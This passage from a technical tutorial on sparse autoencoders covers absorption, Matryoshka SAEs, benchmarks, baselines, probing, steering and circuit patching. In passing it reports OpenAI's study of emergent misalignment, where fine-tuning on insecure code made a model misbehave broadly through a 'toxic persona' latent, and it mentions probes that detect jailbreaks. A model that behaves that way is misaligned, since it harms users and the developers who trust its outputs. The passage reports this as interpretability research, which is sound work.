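The SAE can rebuild the activation perfectly with or without absorption, but absorption halves the penalty. If the decoder vectors must have length 1, the absorbing latent needs a value of √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent. The S latent still works as before on other words that start with S, so the gap doesn't show up in its strongest examples.

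### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues count cases of absorption as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations for each first letter.
2. Find the main latents for that letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latents are active) with recall (how often the latents are active when the feature is present).
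3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. Estimate the effect of removing each other latent. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect clearly exceeds all others and its decoder vector points slightly towards the probe direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It probably underestimates absorption, because it misses words on which the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed feature. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests, avoids this layer limit by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe direction.

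Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later compared SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

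First letters are unusually simple features, so these rates may not apply to other features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts.

The first-letter task also suggests a lower L0 than the decoder proxy does. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, single latents identified letters best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Their recall was poor at lower L0, and their precision was poor at higher L0. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results because the results vary by letter. The difference between the two methods' results is a good reason not to treat 200 as a universal setting.

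### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which contains several SAEs of increasing size, like nested dolls. In their version with 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must rebuild the activation by themselves, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. With x̂ₘ for the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

loss = sum over the sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

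plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. The code can build each reconstruction by adding to the last:

```python
def nested_loss(x, f, dec, b_dec,
                sizes=(2048, 6144, 14336, 30720, 65536)):
    x_hat, start, loss = b_dec, 0, 0
    for end in sizes:
        x_hat = x_hat + f[:, start:end] @ dec[start:end]
        loss = loss + (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum(1).mean()
        start = end
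    return loss
```

Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. On the word " short", the smallest SAE has a squared error of 1 if the S latent is active, because only the "short" feature is missing, and 2 if the S latent is inactive, because both features are missing. Absorption now increases the smallest SAE's error, and the later latents can't remove that increase.

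At an L0 of 40, this change had the following effects on Gemma 2 2B:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests of whether removing a concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Training with five sizes took about 50% longer. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a similar method with an efficient sparse decoder increased the time per step by about 25%.

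The main drawback of nesting SAEs is more hedging, because the smallest one is narrow. If it has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", blending some of "short" into the S latent lowers its error. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller SAEs less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child feature ("short") to the parent latent's encoder vector, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weights can make the two effects roughly cancel.

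On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each step down in size improved several measures over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. With five sizes, the smallest SAE gets a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. No single set of weights is likely to suit every feature.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested SAEs may still learn different latents when the training run or sparsity level changes.

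### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Toy models with a few features are too easy to show which training methods are better. Tests on language models are noisy, and the true features are unknown. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) introduces a larger artificial test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features are common, but most are rare. About two thirds belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and only one sibling can be active at a time. The features are also randomly correlated with one another.

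The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five kinds of SAE, and none recovered the features perfectly. They matched each latent with its closest feature and measured how well the latent's activity indicated that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was available in the activations. The two scores don't cover exactly the same features, but the gap between SAEs and probes resembles the one researchers find on language models.

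The benchmark also confirms that an SAE can reconstruct well and still learn poor latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but learned the best latents.

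An L0 of about 25 suited most of the SAEs, although the true L0 is 34. This is probably because an SAE with 4,096 latents has no latent for most of the features, so fewer latents need to be active. An L0 estimated for one width may therefore not suit another.

At an L0 of 15, many latents died in BatchTopK SAEs, and even more died in Matryoshka SAEs, despite the auxiliary loss. These latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to be useful. The dead latents seem to explain why Matryoshka SAEs did much worse at low L0.

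The auxiliary loss caused part of the problem because it trained every dead latent on the error of the full SAE. A dead latent among the first 128 should instead help reduce the much larger error that remains when the SAE uses only those 128. A separate auxiliary loss for each nested size reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

### What synthetic data leave out

The artificial activations satisfy the assumption behind SAEs that each feature is a single direction. If an SAE can't recover the features from these activations, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a language model, where some features may not be single directions.

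Success on the benchmark would be much weaker evidence than failure, because nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how many form hierarchies, so the benchmark's settings are guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption of linear features. Their results show that SAEs fail even when the assumption holds, but in a real model the assumption could also be wrong.

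### Choosing width and L0

For a new SAE, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Choose the width first.** A narrow SAE hedges more and a wide one absorbs more. For a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters, 32,768 latents is a reasonable start, since the L0 experiments used that width. If general concepts matter, use a Matryoshka SAE with reduced weights for the smaller sizes.
2. **Train short runs at several L0 values**, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. They can share one stream of activations. For the SAE with 16,384 latents in the previous section's cost table, five runs would then take only about 40% more compute than one.
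3. **Plot the decoder similarity against L0.** Reject values where it rises steeply at the low end, and start with the lowest value above that rise. Don't choose by reconstruction error.
4. **Test known concepts.** Take labelled examples of a few concepts that matter to the project, and compare the precision and recall of the best latents at each L0. If this disagrees with the decoder similarity, the labelled test is more relevant to the project.
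5. **Check for absorption and dead latents**, especially at low L0.
6. **Approach the chosen L0 from above** if it changes during training.

Anyone who changes the width should repeat the L0 comparison. The same checks can help choose among the released SAEs for a layer.

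## Testing trained sparse autoencoders against random networks and simpler methods

An SAE with a well-chosen width and L0 may still reveal little about what the language model learned. Its latents may reflect regular patterns in the text itself, and among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit almost any label by chance. To check for these problems, researchers compare SAEs with random networks, SAEs trained from other seeds, and simpler methods for the same task.

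### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In the 2023 study of a one-layer model, latents from a network with shuffled weights did surprisingly well on an automatic interpretability test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar controls on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

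- the trained model
- the model at its random starting point, before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn with the same mean and variance as the original weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise instead of an embedding each time a token occurs

Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples. In the main test, it then used the explanation to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. The score is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random positive example gets a higher rating than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

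In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped. Only the version with fresh noise scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did relatively badly, so the test can sometimes distinguish them from trained ones.

In every version except the noise one, a token starts as the same vector each time. The results suggest that this is why random networks do so well, since even random layers then turn the token into similar activations, and the SAE can learn a latent for it. One latent from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on the word "trainers", so it was easy to explain even though the model had learned nothing about trainers.

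Sparse structure can also survive random weights. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before. Nonlinear layers are harder to analyse, though in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs seemed to preserve or even increase this kind of structure.

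One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, let pₜ be token t's share of the latent's total activation over its strongest examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained model, since the noise version had it too, but latents with both high entropy and a good explanation were characteristic of the trained model.

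So the result doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. It shows that a high average score is poor evidence of learned features. The control is easy to set up on a second copy of the model, with gradients off:

```python
for p in random_model.parameters():
    p.normal_(p.mean().item(), p.std().item())
```

In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe another way that averages can mislead. Suppose 990 latents score 0.9 but are each active on only 0.1% of tokens, while 10 latents score 0.2 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting each latent by how often it is active gives 0.32, which better reflects what someone would see on an ordinary passage.

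### Randomising part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values in one baseline and the encoder vectors in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting vector at 0.8 or above.

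They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. At an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of a city | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test swaps latent values between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but doesn't change its answer about which language Parisians speak.

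The soft-frozen SAE, however, is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by 37 degrees, so it can be a mix of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a learned direction. The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter control, and most of their results were clearly worse. They explained only about 0.6 of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the editing test.

Classification with one latent is the exception. At an L0 of 225, an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE, and one with a frozen encoder still scored 0.65. With so many latents to choose from, one can score well by chance, so the test is weak evidence of whether the SAE learned the right directions.

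Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. A new kind of SAE that clearly beat all three baselines would have better evidence behind it than most SAEs have now.

### The same data with a different seed

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

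Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Even with nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

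Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but some unshared latents were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87, although its similarity to the latent matched with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

The instability depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Wider SAEs and higher values of k reduced overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, which fits Delisle and Tan's results on the most important latents in GPT-2. More data may not solve the problem. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

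Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. That seems right, so if one SAE has no latent for deception, an SAE trained with a different random seed might still have one.

They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may partly explain why some latents in neighbouring layers are similar.

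### Linear probes and SAE probes

A linear probe predicts a yes-or-no property from an activation x:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here p is the estimated probability of "yes". Training adjusts the direction w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, a method called logistic regression. An SAE probe is the same classifier with the values of k latents in place of x.

A single latent is close to a linear probe, because its pre-activation is also a dot product with x plus a constant. But its direction comes from SAE training rather than from labelled examples, so an SAE could help most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

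Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline had made the front page. They built the probes from the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

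They tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's existing methods would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, first without SAE probes and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also didn't improve the average with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. With wrong labels in the training data, they did no better than logistic regression.

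They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent identified "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a prompt, and gave its baseline the highest value of each raw coordinate. That is a weak baseline, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have little reason to mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a better one, which learns which tokens to attend to:

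score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of q·xₜ over the tokens

On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used the whole prompt won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

Smith and colleagues worked on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data included some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hardest test used new datasets and jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

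A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 even on this test. Single latents couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed about half the gap.

Part of the gap came from information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe on the reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on the new data than one on the original activation. But Smith and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap the SAE caused. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to represent it.

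### Steering

Steering a model means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it writes, so that the text moves towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, using 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a small set of training examples for each concept. A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

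score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method can't succeed by filling every answer with the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects concepts in text. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
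| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | not applicable |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It needs no SAE and hardly any computation, and it beat SAEs on both tasks.

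Choosing latents with the training examples raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, so poor labels caused much of their trouble with detection. It didn't help with steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well.

In the main reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) matched Gemma Scope latents with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They dropped latents that were unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

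This is good evidence that *AxBench* underrated what the best latents can do. It is weaker evidence about SAEs as a general tool, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that the method handled best. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may not find a latent for it.

### Whether training measures predict usefulness

Explained variance and L0 take little compute to measure, so researchers would like to use them to predict how useful an SAE will be. *SAEBench* tested whether this works by evaluating more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures. These include reconstruction, automatic interpretability and practical tasks such as removing an unwanted correlation. For that task, the experimenter starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, sets a few gender-related latents to zero, and checks whether the classifier gets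 better at recognising profession.

SAEs that reconstructed activations better at a given L0 did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but were best on five of the eight measures at the usual values of L0. ReLU SAEs had the worst recovered loss, but wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were best at classification with one latent.

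Width had mixed effects too. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved recovered loss and interpretability scores in every kind of SAE, but in most kinds it also made concepts harder to separate. A researcher who looked only at recovered loss and interpretability would always choose the widest SAE.

*SAEBench* reports that probes on raw residual stream coordinates scored 0.65 on classification at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, not far below the 0.72 that their ordinary SAE scored.

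### Looking for something unknown

Probing and steering benchmarks use concepts that someone has already named, which suits supervised methods because they learn from labelled examples. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this argument in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

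Smith and colleagues found such a case in their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other differences before the comparison, so the SAE had helped improve the data for the linear probe that outperformed it.

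In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE in a similar way to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. They compared latents before and after the fine-tuning and found one they linked to a "toxic persona". To find it with a probe, they would have had to guess the concept in advance.

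Simpler methods can also reveal flaws in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, unlike the human-written ones. They then ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was most active on punctuation, which points to the same flaw. The SAE still has an advantage when a dataset has several flaws, because it can represent them as separate latents, while a probe merges them into one direction.

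### The dispute over SAE research

After their results on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour, but doubted they would transform interpretability and suspected the field had invested too much in them. Neel Nanda, a co-author, described incremental SAE research in 2025 as a passing fad.

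His objection is mainly to work that slightly improves reconstruction at the same L0, and the *SAEBench* results support it. The objection is weaker against work that addresses specific faults. Smith and colleagues themselves praised Matryoshka SAEs for reducing absorption, and two of them, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, later helped produce Gemma Scope 2.

Others think current SAEs are too flawed to settle the matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most released SAEs have too low an L0. If so, some of the negative results may reflect bad settings. Kantamneni and colleagues partly guarded against this by using the SAEs with the highest L0 at each width. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious form of SAE, as long as nobody treats that hope as evidence that today's SAEs work well.

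When labelled examples of a known concept are available, the evidence favours trying a linear probe first for detection and a prompt first for steering. An SAE is worth trying to find out what concepts a model or dataset contains.

### Baselines to run beside an SAE result

The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The latents are interpretable | The same SAE recipe and scoring on a randomised copy of the model, with token entropy |
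| The SAE found a particular feature | A second SAE with another seed |
| A latent detects a concept | Logistic regression on the raw activations, and on word counts |
| A latent steers the model | A prompt, and the difference in means |
| A new kind of SAE is better | The same SAE with a frozen encoder or decoder |
| A latent reveals a flaw in a dataset | The passages on which a linear probe is most active |

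The function below compares latents with both baselines on detection. It takes NumPy arrays with one row per text, and `train` and `test` contain row numbers.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import CountVectorizer
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegressionCV
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

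def auc(x, y, train, test):
    probe = make_pipeline(
        StandardScaler(),
        LogisticRegressionCV(scoring="roc_auc", max_iter=2000))
    probe.fit(x[train], y[train])
    return roc_auc_score(y[test], probe.decision_function(x[test]))

def compare(acts, latents, texts, y, train, test, k=16):
    yes, no = train[y[train] == 1], train[y[train] == 0]
    gap = np.abs(latents[yes].mean(0) - latents[no].mean(0))
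    top = gap.argsort()[-k:]              # chosen on training data only
    words = CountVectorizer().fit(texts[train]).transform(texts).toarray()
    return {"activations": auc(acts, y, train, test),
            "latents": auc(latents[:, top], y, train, test),
            "words": auc(words, y, train, test)}
```

If word counts do as well as the latents, the task is too easy to show that the latents capture anything beyond vocabulary. A second test set from another source, or in another language, makes the comparison more demanding.

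## Patching a direction or a single latent

An SAE latent may detect a concept as well as a linear probe does and still have no effect on the model's answer. To test whether it has an effect, an experimenter can patch only that latent, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Splicing in an SAE

An SAE splits an activation x into a reconstruction and an error:

x = decode(f) + e

Here f holds the latents' values, and e is whatever the reconstruction misses, so the equation is exact however poor the SAE is. To patch latent j, the experimenter replaces its value fⱼ with its value f′ⱼ from another run, decodes again, adds the same e, and lets the forward pass continue. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the changed latent cancels:

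new x = x + (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the latent's decoder vector. If the latent has a value of 2 in this run and 7 in the other, the patch moves the activation 5 units along dⱼ.

SAELens' `encode` and `decode` accept ordinary PyTorch tensors, so a plain hook is enough. This function uses the Gemma 2 2B setup from the section on larger models:

```python
def patch_latent(ids, i, pos, j, value):
    def hook(module, args, output):
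        x = tensor_of(output).clone()
        f = sae.encode(x[:, pos])
        new = f.clone()
        new[:, j] = value
        x[:, pos] += sae.decode(new) - sae.decode(f)   # keeps the error
        return (x,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else x
    with model.model.layers[i].register_forward_hook(hook):
        return model(ids).logits[0, -1]
```

Setting a latent to the value it already has should leave the logits unchanged. If it doesn't, the code is probably dropping the error.

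Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the ordinary run, 2.2 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 1.9 when the latent is also set to zero. Comparing 1.9 with 3.0 attributes an effect of 1.1 to the latent, but 0.8 of that comes from leaving out the reconstruction error. Even the remaining 0.3 may not match the latent's effect in the ordinary run, because the later layers receive an activation without the error. For example, a head that normally reads the latent may no longer attend to that position.

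Keeping the error also has a drawback. If the SAE captures only part of a feature, the rest stays in e or in other latents, and the patch leaves it unchanged. A weak effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Two more patches can help, one that replaces all the latents and keeps e, and one that replaces only e. If replacing only e has a large effect, the SAE has missed something that matters to the task. Replacing all the latents and e together is the same as patching the whole activation.

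### Circuits made of latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied this decomposition throughout Pythia 70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and treated each latent and each SAE error, at each token position, as a separate component. They estimated each component's effect with integrated gradients, kept the components whose effects were above a threshold, and then did the same for the connections between them.

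Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb has to agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". The corrupted prompt changes the subject's number. On average across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

That comparison overstates how well the latents do, because some of the 100 components were errors, and an error is a whole vector rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could do, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The errors made up only 1% to 15% of the activations' variance, so variance was a poor guide to how much of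 the behaviour depended on them. The latents were also necessary, since ablating just a few of the circuit's components eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, which left 86 components for sentences like the one about the athlete. Some latents detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. This account of the grammar is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends on components they did not label.

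### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia 70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 latents, read the text on which each was active, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

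| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used only the original, unbalanced data. The neurons did worse even though the researchers had the advantage of choosing them with labels from the balanced set. The researchers could not choose neurons by inspection because almost none were interpretable.

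This is one of the clearest practical successes for SAEs, because an ordinary probe trained on the same data cannot distinguish the wrong cue from the right one. It is also a favourable case, since gender is easy to recognise in a biography and one person can read 67 latents. A subtler cue might have no latent that a reader would recognise.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later work moved from SAEs towards transcoders, which predict an MLP's output. In 2025, researchers traced circuits with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later ones. This produces an attribution graph, which shows the estimated influences between latents on a particular prompt. Attention makes these graphs hard to read because many heads can carry the same influence. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*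 (2025) reports that training GPT-2 further to use sparse attention reduced the number of heads required to account for 90% of an influence in its graphs by a factor of 3.4.

Researchers still use SAE circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts a Gemma Scope SAE into the residual stream after each of 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. Only latents whose values differ between the clean and corrupted prompts can get a score, which leaves 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example (2.5% to 7.3% of the total).

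In a TopK SAE, a patch can change which latents are active. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.4. If a patch in an earlier layer adds 0.3 to the third, the third latent turns on and the second turns off. A graph that only follows the latents active before the patch misses this swap. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports much better predictions from selecting the top k again after the predicted changes, but leaves open whether this leads to more faithful circuits.

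The strongest challenge to circuits of latents came from circuits of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B and got nearly perfect circuits from about 200 MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, although those coordinates have no special meaning. Using the values just before the output matrix instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

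Neurons need no extra training and leave no error term, so they are now a necessary baseline for any claim that latents give smaller circuits. But a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret, since many neurons are polysemantic.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A latent's decoder vector is one direction among many. An experimenter can also patch along a direction v of length 1 without using an SAE:

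new h = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Here h is the activation in the run being patched, and h′ is the activation in the source run. The patch replaces the amount of v in h with the amount in h′ and leaves h unchanged in every direction at right angles to v. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to find v, uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the output as intended when patched.

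Such a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway like those that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, even if the model never uses the direction. A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output reads only the second. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), so the output is 0 in both runs. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2:

v·h′ − v·h = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2

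new h = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching the whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the output at 0.

The first coordinate differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is the same in both runs, so patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. The diagonal direction combines them, so when we patch along it, the difference in the first coordinate determines how far the second moves. The patched state, (0, 1), doesn't occur in either run.

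Patching a latent could cause the same problem, since its encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. SAE training makes the problem somewhat less likely because it optimizes for reconstructing normal activations, whereas DAS optimizes for changing the output through any available pathway.

### The evidence in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the name-prediction task. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence, once in the MLP neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. They then patched between prompts with the two names in opposite orders:

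| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
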